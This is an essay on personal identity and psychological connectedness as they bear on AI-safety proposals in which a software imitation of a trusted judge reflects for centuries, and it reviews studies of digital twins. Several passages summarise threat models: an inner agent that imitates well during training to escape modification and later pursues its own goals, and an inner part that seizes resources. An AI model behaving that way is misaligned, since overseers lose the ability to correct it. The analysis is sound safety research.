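# Fading psychological connectedness and whether a long-running imitation remains the person copied

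## What is a long-running imitation, and what does it mean for connectedness to fade?

Psychological connectedness consists of direct mental ties between a person at one time and a person at another. These ties include a memory of an earlier experience, a belief that lasts from one year to the next, and an intention that someone forms on Monday and carries out on Friday. Neighbouring days of a life may share thousands of these ties, while days decades apart share far fewer. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) made the notion central to the modern debate about personal identity, which asks what makes someone at one time and someone at another time the same person.

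The notion also bears on a group of proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful artificial intelligence from doing harm. Under these proposals, a software imitation of a trusted person would make hard decisions, and it could think for centuries before answering. The original is the person whose conduct earned the trust. An imitation is any system that thinks and acts as the original would, whether it learned to do so from records of behaviour or engineers copied it from the brain. Researchers call the copied kind an emulation, and nobody has yet made one of a human. Centuries of thinking would presumably weaken or break many of the psychological connections to the person who began it. Is the late thinker still that person, and does the trust that the original earned extend to it? These questions are easy to confuse, but they may have different answers.

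### Why imitate a person

To act well, a powerful machine needs a goal, but nobody knows how to write down human values in a form it could safely pursue. People disagree about ethics, and even someone with settled views could not list them precisely enough to ensure that a machine following the list literally would never do something that person would hate. One alternative is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

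Imitating a trusted person is a concrete way of doing this. A good judge may not be able to say what makes her judgments good, since much of her skill lies in habits she has never put into words. A system that does what she would do should inherit those habits without anyone having to describe them.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such a system would probably also be safe in a more basic sense. They consider programs that see records of what humans did in various situations and adjust themselves until they give those actions a high probability. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would then accept human extinction, so a program that took total control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Training pushes the program toward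 behaviour that nobody could tell from a human's. Anyone who predicts that an advanced imitator would destroy humanity therefore has to explain how the training goes so badly wrong.

Cohen and Hutter answer six such explanations, most of which posit a goal-directed part inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour. In one, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicting well requires choosing what to attend to. Some part of the program makes these choices in order to predict accurately, and it works out that it could predict better if it first seized the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has never observed its choices affect anything beyond the computation it is part of. It has no reason to model itself as acting on Earth, because a model limited to that computation is simpler, fits everything that has happened so far, and serves its goal just as well.

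David Krueger offers a different explanation: "achieve X in the best possible way" may be a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so the learner might adopt it and pursue X by superhuman means. Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner has to fit its whole record at once, and the record contains nobody who secured a goal by first taking over the world. They also consider a deception scenario adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which an inner agent with its own goals imitates well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues those goals afterwards. They reply that such an agent would do nothing during training except approve the output of some other part that does the imitating. A constant could do that job, so training would tend to overwrite the agent. Cohen and Hutter admit that this last reply is not conclusive.

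If they are right, the imitation will go on behaving like a human being. That is substantial reassurance, but it doesn't settle what a human being would become after three centuries of thought. The premise that no human has ever taken control of humanity and ended it is based on lives of ordinary length. Not ending humanity is also a low standard here, because an imitation could meet it and still reach bad conclusions about what humanity should do.

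In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can query a demonstrator, the one whose behaviour it learns. The queries become rare very quickly. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, there is an upper bound on how likely it becomes when the imitator acts instead. For a run of 300 years, the bound therefore compares the imitation with a person who acts for 300 years. If that person would probably do something terrible in year 250, the theorem does not show that the imitation is unlikely to do it too.

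The safety case also applies more narrowly than the word "imitation" may suggest. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as reinforcement learners, which pursue a reward, with a penalty for departing from a base model that only predicts. The base model is the imitator, and a trusted-person proposal would need a system that remains an imitator.

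The more practical problem with imitation is its limited capability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) grants that imitation has many of the same safety benefits as its own method, in which a model predicts what humans would write under chosen conditions, including humans who do not exist yet. But it objects that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. An imitation of a wise judge would be about as wise as the judge. If no living person can do a task, such as settling what an immensely powerful machine should aim at, a proposal that relies on imitation has to add something to the person, and several proposals add time.

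### Centuries of thought

The best-known example comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tries to define a goal for an AI precisely without listing any values. The definition combines a mathematical model of one human brain with an imaginary environment in which that brain has unlimited computing power and as much time as it needs to work out what is good. The AI's goal is whatever this process would finally output. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on the proposal, describes the modelled brain as spending centuries in reflection and returning a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are.

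The AI has to reason about what this simulation would yield, but it need not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to reasoning about the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to define but which nobody could hope to compute. An AI that could not calculate the final answer might still be fairly sure of parts of it, for example that a decent person who thought for a long time would not end up favouring torture.

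Christiano did not think the scheme adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. To his knowledge, though, it was the first precise specification of a goal to meet what he called the "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and the result would not be obviously terrible. A later reply in the thread *What is paul-boxing?*, evidently his, separates two ideas in the post. The first is to specify a person as the simplest model that fits their observed inputs and outputs. The second, which he thinks is probably more important, is to learn someone's considered values by seeing what they would actually do in a favourable environment. He adds that a description of a mind, or a description in words, should serve only as a pointer. An instruction like "do whatever it is that people want" is much less fragile than an attempt to say what people want.

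Others were discussing the same general plan at the time. *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* recalls proposals to upload a number of wise humans and run them at high speed so they could figure everything out. It reports that attention has since moved toward AI systems that would work out the structure of the human mind for themselves. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objected that Christiano's version passes the hard work to simulated people. It favours identifying the human decision procedure and idealising it by that procedure's own criteria. The objection describes Christiano's version fairly. If simulated people do all the work, the result is only as good as they are, and they have to stay good for as long as the work takes.

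In the discussion under *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, one reader raised this problem in response to an informal example of a person who spends a hundred years on a moral question. If a kidnapper put you in a box and told you to spend the rest of your life on an obvious question, such as whether to cure a man named Brad of cancer, you might grow resentful, fall mentally ill after the first ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. The objection is that a simulation started from a snapshot of your brain would go through exactly the same thing, and so would go wrong because it is accurate.

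The proposal's author answered that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably start by building a very pleasant place to work and a community to work with. He conceded that values might change in other ways. Someone who wakes among apparently infinite computers will soon realise that they are in a hypothetical situation, which could alter their views on whether people in hypothetical situations matter morally. Another reader thought the task impossible for one person. The first simulated person would have to create a productive society of other emulations and protect both its members and themselves from value drift, meaning changes in what people value that they would not have endorsed beforehand. Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, has raised a related objection to ten thousand years of thought.

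*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the scheme was meant to spare its designers from having to say what is right and wrong, but instead leaves them to decide how long to run the simulation. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but they have hardly any intuitions about how long the simulation should run. The essay allows that the simulated thinker's moral views might settle down in the long run, in which case the exact stopping time would matter little. Nobody has observed a mind reflect for that long, so this possibility is untested.

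### Alice at fifty, and after 300 years

Suppose Alice is a fifty-year-old judge with a long record of fair decisions, including some that ended friendships. People who lost in her court still speak well of her. Engineers make an imitation of her that thinks as she does on the day it starts. They ask it to reflect for 300 years on a very important question and then report back.

These are years of subjective time, the time that the imitation's own thinking takes. It need not match the clock. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, notes that with abundant computing power emulations could operate at higher speeds than humans, and remarks that it would be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable and humane. Suppose that Alice's imitation runs at 1,000 times human speed. The figure is an assumption, chosen for easy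 arithmetic. Then

300 years ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 years ≈ 110 days.

A subjective day takes about 86 seconds of real time. An engineer who checks on the imitation every morning finds that it has lived two years and nine months since the last visit. The human Alice, if she is still alive, ages less than four months during the whole project, while her imitation goes from 50 years of remembered or inherited life to 350.

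So 300 years of reflection would look from outside like a spring and part of a summer, and this makes it tempting to treat the report at the end as something that Alice said after thinking it over. The reasoning behind that attitude is short:

1. Alice is trustworthy.
2. The imitation is faithful to Alice.
3. Therefore people can trust the conclusions that the imitation reaches after 300 years.

The conclusion mentions time, but neither premise does. The evidence for the first premise is what Alice did up to the age of fifty, so it includes nothing about her at 350. It supports the claim that she is trustworthy at fifty, and perhaps that she will be at sixty or seventy, since other people's lives give some idea of how judges age.

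"Faithful" in the second premise can mean two things. It may mean that the imitation matches Alice on the day the engineers make it. The premise then covers only the start of the run, and the imitation could turn into almost anything afterwards. Or it may mean that the imitation does at every moment what Alice would have done had she lived through the same years. This claim is far stronger, but it still doesn't establish the conclusion. A perfect imitation would reproduce the way Alice changes, including any change for the worse, and after 300 years would report just what a 350-year-old Alice would report. Nobody has observed a 350-year-old Alice, and the imitator described by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda could not query one either. Its only demonstrator is a woman of fifty, who will have aged just 73 days when the imitation reaches year 200.

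Resetting the imitation to its first state every subjective morning would prevent the change. It would then remain Alice at fifty for as long as the computers ran, but it could never build on more than one day's thought. Leaving notes for the next morning would help, but change would then accumulate in the notes instead of in the mind.

The argument also depends on the premise that whatever made Alice trustworthy at fifty is still present in the thinker who reports at the end. One natural reason to believe this is that the thinker *is* Alice, since a person's good character belongs to the person. Whether this is a good reason depends on what being the same person involves, and connectedness bears on that question.

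### Chains of days

The modern discussion starts from John Locke, who suggested in the seventeenth century that memory makes someone the same person over time. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, finds the suggestion clearly false as it stands. If it were true, nobody could forget anything they had done, yet Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. He first repairs the suggestion by allowing chains of memory. A woman may remember nothing of some day twenty years ago, but on each day since, she remembered some of the day before, and these overlapping memories link her to that day. He then adds ties other than memory. An intention is connected to the act that carries it out, and a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature connects a person at two times if it persists. With these ties, Parfit can say that someone with complete amnesia continues to exist, which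 Locke denied.

He then defines two relations. Psychological connectedness is "the holding of particular direct psychological connections". It comes in degrees, since a person today might have several thousand connections to a person yesterday, or only one. A single connection would not be enough to make them the same person. Parfit thinks that nobody can define exactly how many would be, but that it is enough to have at least half the number of direct connections that hold from each day to the next in the life of nearly every real person. He calls this strong connectedness. Psychological continuity is "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness".

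For Alice's imitation, the days in this definition have to be subjective days. The imitation lives through nearly three years in one day of clock time, and no ordinary person keeps half of the connections that hold over a day for that long.

Parfit needs both relations because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it must also hold between X and Z. "Taller than" is transitive, but "friend of" is not. Parfit uses Bertrand Russell to show that identity is transitive: if Bertie was the philosopher Russell, and Russell was the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie was the author of that book. Parfit is strongly connected to himself yesterday, when he was strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on back through the years. Yet he is not strongly connected to himself twenty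 years ago, because he has only a few memories of any day in that period and the other ties have weakened too. He is still the same person as that younger man. By a criterion of identity, Parfit means what identity necessarily consists in, which must itself be transitive, so strong connectedness cannot be the criterion.

Suppose that nearly every actual person keeps 1,000 connections over any one day, so that 500 count as strong connectedness. Suppose also that someone has 1,000 connecting features on Monday, and each day loses 100 of those original features and gains 100 new ones. Each day shares 900 features with the next, well above the threshold. After five days, 500 of Monday's features remain, which is just enough. After six days, 400 remain, so the person is no longer strongly connected to that Monday, even though each day was strongly connected to the next. After ten days, none of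 Monday's features remain. Real minds do not lose features this quickly or regularly, but the same reasoning applies to a slower loss over a longer time.

Continuity does not have this problem, because a chain from X to Y and another from Y to Z join to make a chain from X to Z. In the example, the person on the tenth day after Monday is continuous with the person on Monday, even though they have no direct psychological connection to them. Parfit therefore bases his Psychological Criterion of identity on continuity. Under this criterion, X today is the same person as Y in the past if and only if X is psychologically continuous with Y, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched into two lines.

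A stage is a person or an imitation as it is during one short period. If Alice's imitation is strongly connected from each subjective day to the next, then continuity holds through all of the roughly 109,600 days in three hundred years, whether the last stage keeps nearly all of Alice's convictions or none of them. Connectedness fades when direct ties to an early stage grow fewer while this chain of day-to-day connections holds. An engineer who compared only neighbouring days could truthfully report each day that the imitation was much the same as the day before.

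Parfit bases identity on continuity, yet he says that connectedness is the more important of the two, "both in theory and in practice". His earlier essay *Later selves and moral principles* helps to explain why, and compares the two relations to kinship. In one sense of "related to", all of someone's relatives are equally related to them, parents and remote cousins alike. This tells us very little, because kinship has degrees, which "closely related to" captures. Continuity works like "related to", and connectedness like "closely related to". If we know only that a stage is continuous with Alice, we don't know whether its relation to her is close, like a daughter's, or distant, like a remote cousin's, and anyone deciding whether to rely on it will want to know.

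### What more there could be to being Alice

All this assumes that a person's identity over time is made up of such ties. Parfit calls such views Reductionist. Their central claim is that identity over time just consists in certain more particular facts, physical or psychological. Reductionists may add that these facts can be described impersonally, without presupposing that they belong to the life of the same person. On this view, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body with its brain, and a series of linked thoughts, experiences and deeds.

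Those who reject this hold that identity involves something further. In the best-known version, a person is a separately existing thing distinct from the brain, the body and the experiences, such as a soul or a Cartesian ego. In another version, which Parfit names the Further Fact View, there is no such separate thing, but being the same person is still a fact over and above all the continuities. Many people who do not believe in souls seem to think this way about their own future. They feel that whoever wakes up tomorrow must be either simply them or simply someone else, whatever that person's memories and character are.

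Parfit's favourite way of weakening this conviction is to discuss nations, about which most people are already Reductionists. France exists, but not apart from French territory and the citizens who live together on it in certain ways. The Norman Conquest weakened the continuities of people and political system that made up England, and the question of whether the nation survived may have no clear answer. Even so, a historian who knows how far each continuity was weakened knows all there is to know about England's survival.

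A club is a smaller-scale example of the same point. Its meetings stop, and some years later a few of the old members start meeting again under the old name and rules. Is it the same club, or a new one exactly like it? If no rule of the club covers the case, "this is the same club" may be neither true nor false. Parfit uses this as a test of what people believe. Anyone who can accept, without feeling puzzled, that a thing's identity might be indeterminate is a Reductionist about that thing. Most people accept this about clubs but resist accepting it about themselves.

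The two views disagree about the last stage of Alice's imitation. Suppose someone had a full account of what it remembers of her life, which of her intentions it still pursues, which of her beliefs and traits it has kept, and how each day led to the next. A believer in the further fact would say that this account might still leave out the most important thing, which is whether the imitation is Alice. A Reductionist would say that the account is complete. On this view, "Is it Alice?" may have an answer, or it may be like the question about the club, but an answer would add no new information about the imitation.

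In any case, the further fact would be of little use to the people waiting for that report. Suppose a soul, or whatever else the further fact involves, did pass intact through all 300 years. It would make the last stage Alice even if every conviction she had at fifty were gone, but people trusted her because of those convictions and her habits of judgment. A believer in souls and a Reductionist who are deciding whether to act on the report therefore need to know much the same thing, which is how much of those convictions and habits remains.

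## Is the imitation the person copied even at the start?

Asking whether the imitation remains Alice after 300 years assumes that it was Alice on the first day, which is far from obvious. When the engineers start it, the imitation has no body and has never sat in a courtroom, and Alice herself may still be alive elsewhere. If it wasn't Alice then, it can't gradually stop being her over the centuries.

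### Two trips to Mars

Parfit opens his discussion of personal identity with an imaginary machine, the Teletransporter. He enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner records the exact state of every cell in his body, destroying his body and brain. The record travels to Mars by radio, and a second machine there builds a brain and body exactly like his out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button, and he has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think this is a very fast way to travel, while others think Parfit died on Earth and the man on Mars is someone else.

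In a second story, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a newer scanner records him without destroying his body, so he can talk to his replica on Mars over a video link. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. The replica consoles him by promising to look after his wife and children and finish his book. It seems clear that the replica is not Parfit, because it feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself.

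Parfit separates two senses of "the same". Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If he paints one red, its appearance changes, but it is numerically the same ball. In both stories the replica is qualitatively identical to the man who pressed the button. The machine on Mars builds the replica the same way in both, so the stories differ only in what happens on Earth.

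Emulating Alice would resemble the first story if the scan destroyed her brain, and the second if it left her unharmed.

### Which causes count

Under Parfit's Psychological Criterion, psychological continuity makes someone the same person only if it has the right kind of cause and has not branched. He distinguishes three versions, which differ over which causes are the right kind.

On the Narrow version, psychological connections must have their normal cause. Suppose that a fall knocks a climber unconscious, and his companion tells him afterwards what the companion had shouted just before the fall. Years later, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people never remember the last moments before such a blow. His impression comes from his companion's account, so it is not a memory. The normal cause of a real memory includes the continued existence of the brain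 that had the experience. An emulation of Alice runs on a computer instead of her brain, so on this version it is not Alice, however exact it is.

The Wide version allows any reliable cause. Parfit's replica in the first story passes, since the machine works every time. An emulation of Alice would pass too if the engineers had a reliable method. If their method usually produced gibberish but happened to work on Alice, the result would presumably fail the Wide version but pass the Widest, which allows any cause, reliable or not.

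Parfit thinks we don't need to choose between the three views. He imagines artificial eyes that send the optic nerve the same signals as natural ones. If seeing requires the normal cause, a person with these eyes does not see, but what they have is just as good as seeing. Likewise, if continuity with an abnormal cause is not enough for identity, it may still be as good as identity.

The condition about branching applies to all three versions. Suppose the engineers start two emulations from one scan of Alice. Each is psychologically continuous with her. If that were enough for identity, both would be Alice, so they would be one and the same. But they are two, since the engineers could switch one off and leave the other running. Continuity can therefore provide identity only when it does not branch.

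If Alice goes home after the scan, she too is a line of psychological continuity from the person scanned, and no version of the criterion makes her emulation Alice. Because the continuity has branched for her as well, the two wider versions, read literally, even imply that the woman who goes home isn't Alice, which is hard to accept.

Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is Relation R, not identity. Relation R is his name for psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, and he thinks it is the relation that justifies caring about a future person as one cares about oneself. For this purpose, he counts any cause as the right kind. On this view, the dying man in the second story should regard his prospects as about as good as ordinary survival, even though the man on Mars is someone else. In the first story, Parfit thinks that "he is me" and "he is someone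 else exactly like me" describe the same outcome, because anyone who knows how the replica came about already knows everything that happened.

### What a learned imitation leaves out

The imitation discussed so far is an emulation, which would carry over Alice's memories because it copies the brain that holds them. A learned imitation is built from records of what she said and did, and may give her answers without having her memories or intentions.

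Parfit says that someone quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember it, somebody really had it, and the apparent memory depends on that experience in the right kind of way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a Venetian bell tower, and Paul confirms that he saw it. Jane therefore has an accurate quasi-memory of Paul's experience. An emulation of Alice would likewise have quasi-memories of Alice's experiences, except that it would receive everything at once.

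A learned imitation is closer to the climber. Its "memory" of Alice's first trial comes from her account in a letter or an interview. The Narrow version rules this out for the same reason it rules out the climber's memory of the shout. The Wide version might allow it if letters and interviews were a reliable route from experience to apparent memory, but they leave out a great deal. Alice may have decided last month to apologise to her sister and told no one. An emulation might carry out that intention, but a learned imitation would have no trace of it.

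Even the Widest version may exclude a learned imitation. Suppose, as before, that nearly every actual person keeps 1,000 connections over a day, so that strong connectedness takes 500. If the records contain evidence of 300 of the features that would normally connect Alice to herself tomorrow, the imitation can inherit at most 300. The rest of its character has to come from other sources, mostly what the system has learned about other people. Some of it may match Alice by luck. If she dislikes sailing, and the imitation dislikes it because people like her usually do, they share a feature, but nothing connects the imitation's dislike to hers. With 300 connections, the first stage is not strongly connected to Alice, so the chain that continuity requires never starts. It would start with 600, but nobody knows what the number would be for a real person with a large archive.

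### Those who require the same brain

Other philosophers accept the Physical Criterion, under which a person continues to exist only if enough of their brain survives to be the brain of a living person, and only if this physical continuity has not branched. They regard teletransportation as "a way, not of travelling, but of dying". For them, neither an emulation nor a learned imitation could be Alice at any point, so fading connectedness has no bearing on whether it is her.

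*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, American Journal of Bioethics, 2024) discusses two cases from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In one, a soldier must carry out a mission that will certainly kill whoever goes, and his superiors let him have a replica made first. McMahan thinks most people would send the replica. In the other, a missile will destroy the Pentagon in a minute, and an employee has just enough time to send a blueprint for a replica to Alaska. Most people think it better to leave a replica than to leave nothing. Together, these reactions suggest that a replica gives people some of what they want from survival, but less than the survival of their own brain does.

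Even people with a practical interest in settling this question disagree about it. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them one day. The respondents rated whole brain emulation as the revival method likely to arrive first for people preserved with today's techniques, but they were divided on whether it would be genuine revival. The sample is small and, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, probably more optimistic about the field than other scientists would be.

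### Digital doppelgängers

The article by Iglesias and colleagues is mainly about a learned imitation, which they call a digital doppelgänger. It is a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) trained further on one person's writing and recorded speech. They assume that current and near-future models have no subjective experience, and ask whether such a copy could still preserve anything that people want from a longer life.

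Iglesias and colleagues consider three things people might want: further experiences, a lasting effect on the world, and the continued well-being of those they love. They assume a doppelgänger can't provide the first, but it might partly provide the others. They describe a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80% of her last book. She trains a model on all her earlier work and leaves a detailed outline of the ending. After her death, her spouse uses the model to produce a final fifth that she would have approved of. Iglesias and colleagues grant that the model intended nothing by the words, but they think it fair to say that she finished the book through it.

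Iglesias and colleagues define Relation D to describe the novelist's tie to this program. It resembles Relation R except that at least one side has no subjective experience. They tentatively rank the reasons for caring about a future being as one cares about oneself. A continuing brain may give the strongest reason, Relation R without one the next strongest, and Relation D the weakest. All three come in degrees, so a high degree of a weaker relation can outweigh a low degree of a stronger one. The novelist might reasonably spend her last lucid months training the model instead of rushing the book, if the model is more likely than her future self to finish it well. They take no position on whether a doppelgänger literally extends a person.

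The journal also published replies. Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers*, accepts that such copies may help with some of these aims, but holds that they will matter when they are conscious. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) warns that using digital twins to secure such goods can be self-defeating. D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, in *I Contain Multitudes*, think people need a variety of doppelgänger designs. If several copies of one person run at the same time, the continuity branches, and each could offer at most something as good as survival.

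Lazaridis's objection has more force for the novelist than for anyone relying on Alice's imitation. The novelist asks whether she has reason to care about the copy for her own sake, and it seems reasonable for her to want someone there to enjoy having finished the book. People who need a decision from Alice's imitation want the decision she would have reached. Relation D, which Iglesias and colleagues measure by outward linguistic behaviour, comes close to what those people need.

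Whether such a system has any lasting mind is a separate dispute. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion. Ten steps of a conversation may run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres. In Birch's view only the written record persists, much as when one doctor leaves and another takes over with the patient's notes. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that a closer comparison would be a replacement who is a functional duplicate of the first doctor, with the same memories and dispositions to think and act, because two running copies of the same model are nothing like two ordinary doctors. They think this replacement would presumably be psychologically continuous with the first doctor.

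They also deny that a simulated character has to be located inside any one copy of the model. They think it emerges in the exchange between the model and the user, much like a "glider", a pattern that moves across a grid of cells in a simple computer simulation called the Game of Life. Here they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them is an efficient, accurate and robust way to predict its behaviour. They claim only that their conclusion is plausible, and they leave open whether characters are conscious.

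If they are right, a learned imitation of Alice could have real beliefs and intentions that persist from one exchange to the next. But this continuity is between the character's own earlier and later states, so it could last 300 years without the character ever having been continuous with the human Alice. The point about the duplicate doctor better supports continuity between Alice and an emulation, because a working emulation would be a functional duplicate of her. On this reasoning, it would be continuous with her on the day it started.

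### How close do the copies come?

Researchers can't yet test an emulation of a person, but they have tested learned imitations of thousands of people. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, points out that being hard to tell from some human is different from being faithful to a particular one. He scores fidelity by asking a judge to pick out the copy from the original. If the judge is right a fraction *p* of the time, the copy scores

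1 − |2*p* − 1|.

The copy gets a perfect score of 1 if the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time, and 0.5 if the judge is right three times in four. The score depends on the judge and on how long the test lasts, since a spouse given a month may notice differences that a stranger would miss in an hour.

Most studies compare answers to questionnaires instead. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An automated interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed surveys and played economic games for real money, and two weeks later they answered the same questions. The researchers gave a language model each person's material and told it to imitate that person. In the original 2024 version, copies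 built from the interviews predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent language model from Anthropic. It reports these results for the survey:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matching the person's first answers |
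|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Copy given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Copy given the interview | 69.4% |
| Copy given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row shows why the first version reported its result as a fraction of people's own consistency. People misread questions, answer carelessly, or have no settled opinion, and some change their minds within two weeks. If Alice would repeat only 80% of her own answers, it makes little sense to call a copy unfaithful for missing the other 20%.

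A person's consistency in repeating their own answers is a standard for judging a copy's accuracy, but a copy can exceed it. Suppose someone is torn on a question and says yes 80% of the time, whatever they said before. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a perfect copy, which wavers in the same way, would match them 68% of the time. A crude copy that always said yes would match them 80% of the time and so score higher than the perfect one.

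Dividing by the retest figure can also make a copy seem more accurate than it is. The best copy in the table reaches 92% of the participants' own consistency, but guessing the most common answer for everybody reaches 75%. The copy therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the participants' own consistency. This is still an achievement, because the researchers had removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

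Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less individual detail. They had copies of 1,784 people, each built from the person's answers to more than 500 questions, and ran 19 new studies in which the people and their copies answered the same questions. They calculated accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the two answers, measured as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a copy that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The copies averaged 0.748. Copies given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, and a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers would have scored 0.629.

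Correlations are more informative because they show whether people who gave higher answers than others had copies that did so too. Across the 164 outcomes Peng and colleagues tested, the average correlation was about 0.20, so the copies accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. When the copies were given only demographics, the average was 0.145. Much of the apparent fidelity to one person in these studies is therefore accuracy about people in general, which is not, in Parfit's terms, a connection to anyone.

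Park and colleagues checked their newer copies for the same fault. Copies given only demographics agreed with a generic model 75% of the time and with the person they were meant to imitate 61% of the time. Copies given the interview and survey answers agreed more often with their own person, 73% of the time compared with 64% for the generic model. The two studies used different questions, models and material for the copies, so the improvement has no single clear cause. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys may predict attitudes well because they are designed to capture them. Many of the tasks that Peng and colleagues set were new.

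Their economic games are closer to what people trust a judge for, because participants' choices affected how much money they and others received. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average. The copies with the most information were off by 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the sample's average for everyone. A two-hour interview may capture how people see themselves but not what they do when money is involved. Alice earned people's trust partly by making decisions that lost her friends, and a learned imitation might reproduce her opinions about fairness far better than her willingness to lose friends by acting on them.

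Copies also tend to be more rational than the people they imitate. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested copies built on several models over 17 tasks and found average accuracies between 68% and 72%, while most correlations on individual items were below 0.30. In one task, around 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for five of the models. Someone might welcome a version of Alice without such biases, but nobody has watched that version try cases for twenty years, and Alice's record is evidence about it only where it decides as she does.

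### What trust needs on the first day

Suppose the scan destroyed Alice's brain and a single emulation is running. On the Wide version of the Psychological Criterion, that emulation is Alice. At midnight an engineer starts a second emulation from the same scan. On this criterion, the first emulation is then no longer Alice, because psychological continuity has branched. Yet nothing inside it has changed, and it would decide every case as it would have a minute earlier. Anyone who had good reason to rely on it before midnight still has that reason.

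Someone can also remain the same person but no longer deserve trust. If a head injury left the human Alice reckless, she would still have the same brain and so, on the Physical Criterion, be the same person, but no court should let her keep hearing cases.

So trust in the first stage may need only fidelity, meaning that the imitation decides as Alice would in the matters people mean to leave to it, whether or not it is her. Fidelity is easier to investigate than identity, because testers can give Alice and the imitation the same unpublished cases and check whether their rulings match as closely as Alice's own rulings match each other when she repeats a case.

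How much such a test can show still depends on what the imitation copies from Alice. If an emulation copies the workings of her brain, it should agree with her on new cases for the same reasons it agreed on the old ones. A learned imitation might have matched her on the old cases because most experienced judges would have ruled the same way. It would then be least reliable in cases where she would have ruled differently from most judges, and those may be the cases people chose her for.

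## How much of the original would be left after centuries?

An imitation that decides as Alice would on its first day could still change over the next 300 years. Nobody knows how much of her would be left at the end, but a simple model can show what the answer depends on. The model's numbers are invented for illustration.

Call the memories, habits, beliefs and other traits that Alice has on the day of the scan her features. Suppose that the imitation loses half of them over the first 50 subjective years, half of the remainder over the next 50, and so on, in the way that a radioactive substance decays. After *t* years,

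share left = (1/2)^(*t*/50).

After 100 years, 25% of her features are left. After 300 years, or six halvings, 1/64 are left, about 1.6%. After 1,000 years, about one millionth are left. A thousand years is a little longer than the life of the biblical Methuselah, whose case the philosopher David Lewis used in his work on identity.

If the imitation loses half of its remaining original features every 50 years, or about 18,260 days, it keeps 99.996% of them from one day to the next. If Alice began with 1,000 features, it would lose about one every 26 days at first. Parfit's strong connectedness requires only half of the connections that people normally keep over a day, so the imitation stays well above that threshold from each day to the next. But by year 50 it has just 500 of Alice's features, barely enough to be strongly connected to her, and by year 300 it has about 16.

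Now suppose that 30% of her features form a permanent core and only the other 70% fade:

share left = 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/2)^(*t*/50).

| Subjective years | Share left with no core | Share left with a 30% core |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 65% |
| 100 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 300 | 1.6% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 30% |

How much of Alice would be left after centuries depends mainly on whether there is a core and how big it is. With a core, the speed of fading hardly matters after 300 years. If the other features halved every 100 years instead of every 50, 39% of all her features would be left, and if they halved every 25 years, 30% would be. Without a core, those rates would leave 12.5% and 0.02%. If the core contained more than half of Alice's features, the imitation would stay strongly connected to her for as long as it ran.

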